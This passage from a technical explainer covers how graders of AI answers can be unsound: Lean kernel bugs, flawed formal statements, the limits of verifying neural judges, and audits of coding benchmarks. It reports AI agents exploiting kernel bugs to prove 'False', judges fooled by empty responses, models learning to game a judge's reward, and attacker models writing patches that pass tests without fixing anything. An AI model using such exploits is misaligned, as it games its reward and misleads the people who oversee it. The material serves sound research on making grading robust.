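The assumption is unavoidable in some form. If every computation ends, a proof of the statement "False" would reduce to a basic proof of it. "False" has no basic proofs, so normalization implies consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so Rocq can't prove the normalization of its full theory. Someone has to assume it or prove it in a stronger theory. John Harrison (2006) met the same limit with the proof assistant HOL Light. He used it to prove the consistency of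 a version without the axiom of infinity, but needed an additional axiom to prove the full system consistent.

Lean's theory is slightly stronger than ordinary set theory (ZFC), so Lean could in principle prove that the earlier grader *T* is sound when *T* searches for a contradiction in ZFC, but not when it searches for one in Lean's own theory.

Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a proof that the kernel follows the rules of its theory. But according to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), nobody has such a proof for the kernel that Lean uses, so the soundness of this grader is still unproved.

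### Soundness bugs in kernels

A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a proof of "False", and every other statement follows from "False". Carneiro reports that nobody found one in the Lean 3 kernel in its entire release history. In 2020, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues counted about one critical bug a year in Coq. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the blog Machine Logic, mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

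Several bugs came to light in Lean 4 in the summer of 2026. The table covers four releases and shows whether the bugs could cause an invalid proof to be accepted by comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. The table's first three rows come from the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), and the last from *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*.

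| Release | Newly fixed soundness bugs | Could they deceive comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | 1 | No |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | 1 | Yes |
| 4.33.0 (10 August) | 3, and 1 possible | One of them |
| 4.34.0 | 3 | No information |

The bug fixed on 28 July had produced a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that when the kernel processed a certain kind of nested type, it dropped parameters the definition didn't use, and so never checked them. Ramana Kumar, working with AI assistance, published a proof with an invalid expression in one of these places. Lean's developers proposed a fix one hour after the bug report and released it after review.

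The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda did check the dropped parameters, but an unrelated bug let the expression through. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the original kernel because its code for such types is a translation of the original. A second kernel therefore helps most when its developers write it independently. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing such a kernel, calls the task "not an afternoon project" but feasible for an amateur.

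GPT-5.6 Sol helped to find the bug fixed on 22 July. OpenAI used AI for adversarial testing and then reported the three bugs fixed in Lean 4.34.0. One of OpenAI's agents used one of those three to prove "False" in two different ways. If a model in training can find such bugs, it can be rewarded for exploiting a flaw that no mathematician would run into. The Collatz exploit required the submission to run its own code inside Lean and send a definition directly to the kernel. A grader whose answer format excluded such code would have rejected it.

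### Errors outside the kernel

A correct kernel doesn't help if the surrounding software reports success without running it, or if the proof relies on a false axiom. Before Lean 4.20.0, a bug in the tactic `apply?` could make an unfinished proof look complete. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

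Another weak point is native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and adds the result as an axiom. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a function that extracts part of a text. For one extreme position, the function's logical definition gives the empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole text. The two results prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from this contradiction. The kernel worked correctly, and Lean listed the added axiom among those the proof used.

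The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends increasingly strict checks:

| Source of error | Check |
|---|---|
| A gap in the proof, an added axiom or native evaluation | Allow only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Code that adds a theorem without sending it to the kernel | Run the stored proofs through the kernel again |
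| Code that changes the meaning of the statement or attacks the computer | Write the statement separately, build the proof in a sandbox, and compare the two statements |
| A bug in one kernel | Use an independent kernel as well |

Comparator performs the last two checks together. Even then, we have to trust Lean's theory, comparator, and the sandbox. We also have to trust that no single proof can exploit bugs in all the kernels at once, and that the statement means what we think it means.

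### When the formal statement differs from the task

Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies this statement, and the proof is easy. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the grader has accepted a wrong answer, because the task also required the output to contain the original items.

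Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such mismatches in five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to score theorem-proving models. They examined 13 versions containing 10,318 problems, many of them duplicates. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with machine-checked evidence of a defect. Half of the 398 were for axioms in one collection, ProverBench. A model can cite such an axiom instead of proving anything. Another 79 warnings came with counterexamples that disproved the statement. These counts are not error rates, since one statement can trigger several warnings and most warnings remain unconfirmed.

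Some defects make the grader unsound and others make it incomplete:

- One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which equality holds. The formal statement contained only the inequality, so half an answer passes.
- In a problem from the collection CombiBench, the assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a trivial proof passes.
- A ProverBench problem swapped two variables in the solution of an equation. The statement is false, so no valid proof exists and the grader rejects everyone.

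Lean's arithmetic can also change the meaning of a statement that looks right. Every operation has to return a value, so 2/0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven defects. Two models had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. On ProofNet, where the defects had made statements too weak, repairs lowered the models' scores. The two kinds of defect shift scores in opposite directions, so an overall score can look plausible even when many statements are wrong.

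Models expose weak formal statements by proving them. Harmonic's system Aristotle proved the formal statement of problem 124 in a database of Erdős's problems, but that statement was weaker than the one Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until then.

Asking a language model to review the statements helps only partly. On 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Having software translate each answer into a formal statement is riskier still, because any answer could be mistranslated. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that does this and then looks for a proof. Of the answers it accepted, 15.5% were wrong, although each had passed a formal check.

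It is safer to fix the statement before any answers arrive and have a person compare it with the task. That one check then covers every answer to the task. But if a model writes the statements for a million training tasks, nobody will read them all.

### Programs with machine-checked proofs

For the doubling task, a grader can require a program *f* and a proof that *f*(*x*) = 2*x* for every whole number *x*. A program that stores the outputs for the tests 0, 2 and 5 no longer passes, because the theorem is false for it. Lean also requires a proof that *f* always halts before it allows ordinary reasoning about *f*, so this grader can handle a correct set only if every program in it halts.

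Such proofs exist for large programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) mentions the operating-system kernel seL4, verified in Isabelle, and the cryptographic library HACL\*, verified in F\*. In *Type Safety via Hoare Logic with Separation and Pure Types* (2026), the verified program is itself a grader, a type-checker written in Lean that accepts a program only if it can derive the stated type by fixed rules. The soundness theorem uses induction. Each rule leads only from true claims to true claims, so a derivation of any length does too. The complete development has about 78,400 lines.

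A library described as verified can also include unproved parts. Symbolic Software (2026), in a public dispute with the developers of the cryptographic library libcrux, reported an error in the formal specification of an encryption method. The proof that the code matched this specification was on a list of proofs for the system to accept without checking, but the project's status page described the component as verified. According to Symbolic Software, the error had been there since August 2024.

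A proof about a program also assumes that the compiler and runtime work correctly. *who watches the watchers* describes a memory error in the runtime of every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it.

### Correct answers without a proof

A grader that requires certificates rejects every correct answer whose author can't supply one. Sometimes supplying one takes no extra work, as with the greatest common divisor, where the certificate is a by-product of finding the answer. For programs, writing the proof can take far more work than writing the program. The original proof for seL4 had about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. Models now do some of this work. Trail of Bits mentions Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines of Lean.

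For some tasks, every sound checker will reject some correct answers, whatever certificates it allows. If an answer has an acceptable certificate, we can find it by trying all certificates in order of length. The answers that a checker can ever accept therefore form a semi-decidable set. The programs that are correct and halt on every input don't form such a set, so every sound checker misses some of them. The same is true of Richardson's expressions, for which no procedure can confirm every correct answer.

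Even when every correct answer has a certificate, some certificates may be too long to submit. If NP and coNP differ, as most computer scientists believe, in every proof system with a fast checker some unsatisfiable formulas have no proof of polynomial length.

Rejecting some correct answers is acceptable when accepting a wrong one would do much more harm. A mathematician gains little from a claimed theorem without a proof, and the operator of a medical device may prefer to reject a correct program than to run a faulty one. Wrongful rejections are often acceptable in training too, since Egashira and colleagues found that they mostly slowed learning. But if a model never writes a valid certificate for some kind of task, it gets no reward on those tasks and learns nothing from them.

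Requiring proofs works badly for a benchmark meant to measure how well models program, because the scores would also depend on how well the models write proofs. It is also unfair to students who have learned to solve a problem but not to use Lean. For an essay or a summary, there is no formal statement to prove.

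## Graders that are neural networks

When answers are in everyday language, or when nobody can state the task formally, developers often use a trained language model, called a judge, to decide which answers to accept. A judge is a program, so the same definition of soundness applies to it. But it computes its verdict from millions or billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads a parser's code.

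Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each symbol of a text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through several layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes a weighted average of the lists at other positions for each position, and a small network then transforms the result. A transformer encoder takes the whole text as input and computes one output, which we can treat as "accept" or "reject".

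### Does the network accept anything?

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given transformer encoder accepts at least one text.

If the correct set is simple, checking soundness reduces to checking whether a transformer accepts any text. Suppose a text is correct if a value directly follows every key, as in a settings file. An attention layer that looks at the next position can detect a missing value, so we can build a larger transformer that accepts exactly the incorrect texts that the judge accepts. The judge is sound exactly when this larger transformer accepts nothing.

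We can also translate in the other direction. Given any transformer, we first run it on one text, say "42". If it accepts "42", it accepts something. If it rejects "42", we make "42" the only correct answer. The transformer is then sound exactly when it accepts nothing, so an algorithm that decided soundness for these judges would also answer the question of Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange.

### A proof with tiles

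No algorithm answers that question for every transformer encoder. The proof uses a puzzle with a finite set of tile types and rules for which tiles may be neighbours. The first row has one tile, and each later row has one more than the row before. The puzzle fixes the first and last tiles but not the number of rows. A completed puzzle can record the run of a Turing machine. Each row holds the machine's memory after one more step, the rules allow only rows that follow from the row before, and the last tile marks a halt. Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is therefore as hard as the halting problem.

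We turn a solution into an answer for the judge by writing its rows one after another as a single text. If we number rows and positions from 0, row *r* has *r* + 1 tiles. If a tile in row *r* is at position *k* of the text, its right-hand neighbour is at *k* + 1 and its neighbour in the next row is at *k* + *r* + 1. For example, row 2 occupies positions 3, 4 and 5, and the tile at position 4 has its neighbour in row 3 at position 7.

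A transformer with four layers can check the whole text:

1. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column from its position.
2. The third layer looks up the neighbours and checks the rules.
3. The fourth layer collects the results at the last position, and the transformer accepts if no check failed.

This transformer accepts exactly the solutions of the puzzle, so it accepts something exactly when the machine halts.

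The construction needs hard attention, which uses only the positions with the highest score, and position information that includes the sum 0 + 1 + ... + *i* for position *i*. Both are common in theoretical work. The question remains undecidable even with logarithmic precision, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length, because the numbers in the construction grow only polynomially with the length and therefore fit in that many bits.

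The tile proof doesn't cover softmax attention, which real language models use and which gives every position some weight. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that the question is undecidable for softmax too, even with two attention layers and no information about the order of the symbols. Such a transformer can use only how many times each symbol occurs, but it can test polynomial equations between these counts. Whether it accepts any text at all then depends on whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which is Hilbert's tenth problem again.

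### Limits on length and precision

The table shows how the answer changes with the network and the permitted texts.

| Network | Length of text | Does it accept some text? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, exact arithmetic or logarithmic precision | Any | Undecidable |
| Softmax attention, two layers, no information about order | Any | Undecidable |
| Any class that includes the networks in the first row and gives verdicts in polynomial time | At most *n*, written in unary | NP-complete |
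| The same | At most *n*, written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed-width arithmetic, information about positions that repeats periodically | Any | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed-width arithmetic, any information about positions | Any | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Hard attention to one position at a time, with a rule that a position may look only at earlier ones | Any | EXPSPACE-complete |

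Soundness is the opposite question, so NP becomes coNP, as it did for circuits, and NEXPTIME becomes coNEXPTIME.

A network with fixed-width arithmetic can store only finitely many numbers, so it can't tell all long texts apart. If it accepts a very long text, we can cut out part of it without changing the verdict. With periodic positions, any such network that accepts something also accepts a text whose length is at most exponential in the network's size. We could therefore determine whether the network accepts anything by trying every text up to that length.

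The last row comes from *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) and also holds at fixed precision. EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size grows polynomially with a number *n*, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for *n* = 10. Like the grader *T*, such a judge could pass every test anyone will ever run and still be unsound.

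Some restricted networks are much easier to check. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study when a language model can be certified never to reveal a secret. Their analysis also applies to graders if the permitted prompts are the wrong answers and the forbidden output is "accept". Certification takes polynomial time if a finite automaton describes the wrong answers up to some length and only the final attention step looks at the whole text. Earlier layers must look only at short windows of neighbouring symbols, and the final averaging must use exact arithmetic. With two layers that look at the whole text, certification is coNP-complete.

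Another approach replaces the transformer with a simpler program written in C-RASP, a small language for counting symbols and comparing the counts. Theorists use C-RASP as a stand-in for transformers. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic test of whether one C-RASP program accepts only texts that another accepts. The test translates both programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that has mature verification tools. Learning and checking a program together took at most 300 seconds per benchmark, although no algorithm can succeed on every C-RASP program. A proof about a C-RASP program covers a trained judge only if somebody also proves that the two accept the same texts.

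### Networks of simple units

Verification is also hard for older, simpler networks without attention. These consist of ReLU units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that, for such networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given limits leads to a forbidden output.

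A network can encode a Boolean formula, with each variable as an input between 0 and 1. For the clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*", one unit computes max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*). When all inputs are 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these outputs for all the clauses. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, it also adds *a* − max(0, 2*a* − 1) for each variable *a*, which is 0 when *a* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If the network accepts when the total is 0, it accepts some input exactly when the formula can be made true.

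If we know which units return 0 and which return their sum, the remaining problem is a system of linear inequalities, which a program can solve quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of these states, about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues' solver avoids trying them all by fixing a unit's state only when it has to. They tested it on the networks, of 300 units each, in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

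### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers at a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems for July 2026, which include these:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | A property of every state within fixed bounds, for two to six inputs |
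| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Properties over ranges of five inputs |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label of one image stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| The image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | The label of one image stays the same if one or more pixels change |

These are the sizes of the networks in the problems the organisers set. Verifiers don't solve all of those problems, so the table doesn't show how large a network can be verified. The property to be proved matters as much as the number of parameters. Some of the properties for VGG-16 are as narrow as a change to a single pixel, while the checks that cover a whole range of states use networks thousands of times smaller. The vision-transformer problems also use networks with fewer layers to make verification feasible.

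Some questions about small image changes are still too hard for verifiers to settle. Ladner and colleagues report a test in which α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers. It left 2,994 questions unanswered, about 5%. For one of the classifiers, the share was 14.3%, although developers had trained all six to be provably robust.

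A judge with seven billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger than those vision transformers. To prove it sound, a verifier would have to cover every text, not just the surroundings of one image. The judge's soundness is decidable in principle because it has finite precision and can read only a limited amount of text at once, but there are far too many texts to try them all. Bergsträßer and colleagues contrast the progress on simpler networks with transformers, which "remain largely out of reach".

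Even a successful proof might not apply to the judge as it runs on a computer, because many verification methods assume exact real arithmetic, which computers only approximate. Verifiers can also have bugs, so the competition includes some problems with hidden counterexamples and others with known answers. It awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

### Judges that reason first or draw at random

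Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which makes them more powerful in theory. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that a softmax transformer with unlimited reasoning steps can carry out any computation, if it has suitable information about the distance between symbols. Without a limit on the reasoning, it is undecidable in general whether a judge accepts even one particular answer. Capping the length of the reasoning removes this problem, and developers do that anyway.

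Judges often sample their words at random from probabilities that the network computes. The random numbers are then a hidden input, and a sound judge must reject every wrong answer on every draw. For answers of bounded length, deciding whether it does is still coNP-complete. A developer might settle for a weaker guarantee, that the judge accepts each wrong answer with a probability of at most 1%. According to Feng and Stiller, this is harder to certify exactly, because we have to count the draws that lead to acceptance for each answer.

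If the only random step is the final choice between "accept" and "reject", and the software draws that choice from a table we can inspect, then we can read the probability of acceptance from the table, and certification is in coNP again. If the judge first draws its reasoning at random, the probability of acceptance is a sum over all the reasoning it might have written.

Software usually runs a model on several texts at once, as a batch, and this can change the output even without random choices. Feng and Stiller ran 48 combinations of a model and a secret on every prompt in a fixed set, once in batches and once with single prompts. One combination leaked its secret in one run but not in the other. Repeating the single-prompt run gave identical outputs. A judge's verdict can likewise depend on how the software runs the judge, so a proof or an exhaustive check has to fix those conditions too.

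### Tasks without a formal correct set

If the judge only has to compare a final answer with the key 405, the set *S* of correct answers is well defined, so soundness has an exact meaning even if nobody can prove that the judge is sound. Nobody has a formal description of *S* for an essay, a research proposal or personal advice. A faster verifier or a smaller network wouldn't help in those cases, because there is no formal statement to verify.

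Whether the advice "accept the job in Leeds" is good depends on the person's family, savings and health, and on what happens to the company next year, none of which is in the text. Experts can disagree about an essay even when everything relevant is on the page. We then can neither prove the grader sound nor search for its errors, because no program can confirm that an accepted essay is wrong.

We can define *S* as the answers that a particular panel of experts would approve. This gives the claim some meaning, but proving it would require a formal model of the experts. In practice, we can only ask them about some of the answers.

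A rubric replaces the missing set with a list of conditions. Some can be formal, such as a 200-word limit for a summary. Others, such as "represents the author's argument fairly", still need the same kind of judgment. A proof based on the formal conditions shows only that accepted answers meet those conditions, which a bad summary can also do.

Researchers who verify classifiers of language use a different substitute. In a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the result. For a given sentence, the researchers generate variants with the same meaning and draw the smallest box around all their numbers. The verifier must then prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The box is a formal set, but it may contain sentences that mean something else and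 miss other ways of saying the same thing. The proof also does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

### How often judges accept wrong answers

Without a proof, we can only measure how often a grader accepts wrong answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a short response that contained no solution. The rate of wrong acceptances varied widely between judges and sets of questions, and reached about 80% in the worst cases. Both general-purpose models and models trained to check answers failed. Newer models have since replaced many of those judges, so the rates don't describe today's judges, but they show how far a judge can be from sound on a task with a known answer.

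Zhao and colleagues also trained a judge on additional examples of empty responses, and its rate of wrong acceptances on their test responses fell almost to zero. This fixes the known errors, but it gives little evidence of how the judge would handle kinds of responses the researchers didn't think of.

High accuracy on ordinary answers does little to stop a neural grader from being tricked into accepting wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that model judges recognised correct answers better than rule-based checkers did, but that some patterns in a response could make them accept wrong answers, particularly after developers had fine-tuned the judges for checking. When the researchers used such a judge to reward a model during training, the model learned to produce these patterns, and its rewards rose without a matching improvement in its answers.

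If an answer must pass both a sound checker and a judge, the combination is sound even if the judge makes mistakes, because the judge can only reject more answers. Soundness is not guaranteed if the judge instead rechecks answers the checker rejected, as in *TinyV*, because it might accept a wrong one.

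## What testing a grader can show when soundness cannot be proved

Some graders fit none of the restricted cases, so their developers can only test them. A grader that runs ordinary programs on a few tests is unsound, because a wrong program can pass by storing the expected outputs. A language model that judges free text cannot be proved sound. Developers can still test such a grader to estimate how often it accepts wrong answers and to find some of those answers.

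### Sampling wrong answers

Suppose we draw 3,000 wrong answers at random from those a model produces, and the grader rejects them all. If the grader accepted a share *r* of such answers, the probability of this result would be (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰⁰. For *r* = 0.1%, that is just under 5%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.1%. In general, if the grader rejects all *n* sampled wrong answers, the 95% upper bound on the share it accepts is about 3/*n*.

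At a rate of 0.1%, a grader would still accept about 10,000 of ten million wrong training samples. To show that the expected number is below one, we would need to test the grader on about 30 million wrong answers and have it accept none. Someone would also have to establish, without relying on the grader, that all of those answers are wrong.

The calculation also assumes independent draws. Suppose a grader serves 1,000 tasks and accepts every wrong answer to one of them, so it accepts 0.1% of wrong answers overall. If we take 30 wrong answers from each of 100 randomly chosen tasks, we again have 3,000 answers, but we miss the faulty task 90% of the time. Zhang found errors clustered like this in a set of 250 programming tasks, where repairing the tests for 18 tasks would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded programs.

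The share of wrong answers that a grader accepts is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured both for a four-billion-parameter model on sets of programming problems with public tests. On one set, CodeContests, the tests accepted 8.7% of wrong programs, and 20.7% of accepted programs were wrong. On another, TACO, the tests accepted 12.1% of wrong programs, but 64.5% of accepted programs were wrong. The TACO problems were harder for the model. The two TACO figures imply that only about 6% of its programs were correct, so the wrong programs that the tests accepted outnumbered the correct ones.

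A bound from sampling is no longer valid once training changes which answers the model gives, because a wrong answer it once gave in one of a million attempts can become its usual answer. We can repeat the test during training, but each repetition adds another chance of getting a wrong bound. With 20 independent tests at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, each test must use about 6,000 wrong answers to give the same bound of 0.1%.

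### Searching for accepted errors

A random sample will usually miss answers that the model rarely gives, so developers also search deliberately for wrong answers that the grader accepts, often using another model as the attacker. Finding one that we can confirm is wrong proves that the grader is unsound, which is the semi-decidable half of the question.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) ran such a search on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from real Python projects. Each task has a problem description, a set of tests and a known fix, called the reference patch. Rajan took the first 50 tasks, which come from two projects, and dropped one because its reference patch failed in the test setup.

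For each of the remaining 49 tasks, the attacking model saw the problem description, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. It then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the more promising ones. For each patch that passed, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with the reference patch's. A task failed the audit if any passing patch gave a different result.

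| Attacking model | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference appears on an input from the problem description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference patch, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks, which would have given a rate of 28.6% without a comparison to the reference patch. But on three of those tasks, its only passing patches were the reference fix itself. The 25% to 28.5% that Zhang cites comes from an earlier version of the audit, which lacked this check.

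A patch that behaves differently from the reference isn't always wrong, because some problems have several valid solutions. When a person read Sonnet 4's passing patches, they judged at least one to be an exploit in only 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). So the rate of accepted errors depends on how the designer defines the correct set *S*, and the narrower definition in the table's last column gives much lower rates.

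### What a failed search shows

Sonnet 4 found no errors in 38 of the 49 tasks. With the same tests, at least 17 of those 38 failed the audit in a single run of Sonnet 5.5, and at least 24 failed in one or more of its three runs. Someone who stopped after the first search would have wrongly called these tasks safe, because Sonnet 4 was too weak to find their errors.

If a search finds no wrong answer that the grader accepts, that is evidence about the searcher as well as the grader. The result depends on which model attacked, what information it had, how many attempts it made and how the auditor recognised an error. Repeating the search helps even with the same model. Sonnet 5.5's three runs found 28, 29 and 28 tasks, and 35 in total.

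Submitting deliberately damaged results can also reveal weaknesses that a strong attacker misses. Rajan had an agent based on Sonnet 5.5 attack graders of scientific results in the Terminal-Bench-Science benchmark, with up to an hour for each attempt. The agent passed none of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then took the reference results for 40 tasks, altered them in known ways to make 780 damaged versions, and submitted these to the graders. Five graders accepted results that were clearly wrong. The agent had finished four of those five tasks without finding the weakness.

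The bound of 3/*n* applies to an attacker's own attempts if they are independent. After 3,000 failures and no successes, we can say that this attacker, with the same instructions, succeeds in fewer than about 0.1% of attempts. We can't apply that figure to another attacker, or to a model that is rewarded during training for getting past the grader.

The share of tasks that an attacker can pass also doesn't measure how often ordinary passing submissions are wrong. On another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan's attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. Among 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models, Rajan's checks confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Language models made the final judgments, and Rajan treats the count as a lower bound.

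### Repairs that reject the correct solution

Adding a test to catch a wrong answer that a grader accepted can make the grader reject correct answers. Rajan had a model write such tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on the reference patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch and so would have made the grader reject a correct solution.

Having a language model review the tests was a poor substitute for running them. Its claim that a test would block a wrong patch was false in 30 of the 61 cases that running the test could settle. In one repair run, it reported seven tasks as repaired, but only one was. Developers should therefore run each new test to confirm that it passes on the reference patch and fails on the wrong one. Even then, the grader may accept other wrong patches that the new test doesn't catch.

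### OpenAI's audits

OpenAI has audited two of these benchmarks and mostly found the opposite fault, tests that reject correct solutions. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, covers 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of them. The tests for 35.5% of the 138 tasks required particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions.

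These figures don't contradict Rajan's. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a task whose tests reject correct solutions is likely to be among them, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. Rajan's figure can't either, because all 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's twelve projects. A set of tests can also have both faults. For example, it can require a particular function name but never check what the function does with unusual inputs.

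OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that these tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading, and that OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation. A commenter's independent audit of the full benchmark, reported in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

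The benchmark's maintainers then spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version and, for 23 of them, still found a wrong patch that the grader accepted. So when an audit reports that a share of tasks is "broken", we need to know which fault it counted, because rejecting a correct patch doesn't make a grader unsound.

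### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer can't, in general, detect wrong answers the grader has accepted just by watching the training run, for instance for a sudden rise in reward. The developer also needs other information about which answers are correct. This holds even if the developer records every question, answer and verdict, and all of the model's parameters and gradients.

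The earlier grader, which accepts any text containing "405" as the answer to 27 × 15, gives both "405" and "1405" a reward of 1. It would give the same rewards if "1405" were the correct answer instead. Because training depends only on the rewards, any given training record would be equally probable in either case, so no program could determine from the record alone which answer is correct.

Anyone who can multiply knows that 405 is right, but this knowledge comes from arithmetic, not from the training record. Under the theorem, a person reading the log may still recognise an error, but doing so takes some knowledge of the task beyond the grader's verdicts.

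Moya and colleagues draw three conclusions from this argument, on the assumption that the grader accepts every correct answer:

- **Detection:** an alarm that uses only the record goes off just as often when every accepted answer is correct as when some are wrong.
- **Identification:** a program that labels accepted answers as correct or wrong can't guarantee to be right. If it labels "1405" as wrong with some probability in one world, it does so with the same probability in the other, so in at least one of them it errs at least half the time.
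- **Control:** no adjustment to training that uses only the record can guarantee to make wrong answers rarer without also making correct ones rarer. Making "1405" less likely helps in one world and does harm in the other.

The reward can rise in any of these cases. Let *p* be the share of answers that the grader accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are both accepted and correct is then *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* rises from 60% to 90% while *q* rises from 50% to 80%, the reward goes up by half, but the share of answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 30% to 18%.

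### What independent audits add

An audit, as Moya and colleagues use the term, reveals whether a particular accepted answer is correct. That verdict has to come from a source other than the grader, such as an expert, a formal proof or a much more thorough set of tests.

When errors are common, a small number of random audits of accepted answers can find one. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, 60 independent audits will find at least one error with a probability of about 95%. If 300 audits find none, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of accepted answers are wrong. Each audit samples the current model's answers, so repeated audits can also track the error rate as training changes those answers.

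Audits can also change the training. Moya and colleagues add a correction that pushes the model away from wrong answers found in audits, but only in directions that don't affect how fast the acceptance rate is growing. If the grader accepts every correct answer, making accepted wrong answers rarer without changing the acceptance rate makes correct answers more common by the same amount. Their guarantee requires the audits to cover every accepted error the model produces and the correction to be stronger than the pull of the reward. It also assumes idealised training with exact gradients.

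One experiment tested the method on a small language model that had to replace a row of digits according to given rules, with a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each question included a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong in the others. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new questions, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the auditor checked every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it checked one in four. Because the experiment was designed to encourage the error, it shows that the error can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

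### When accepted errors harm training

Wrong answers that the tests accepted did little measurable harm in Zhang's experiment, which used real tests with naturally occurring faults. Zhang trained models on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. One group of runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred extra tests per task instead of the originals. The runs were otherwise the same, and Zhang had fixed the main comparisons in advance.

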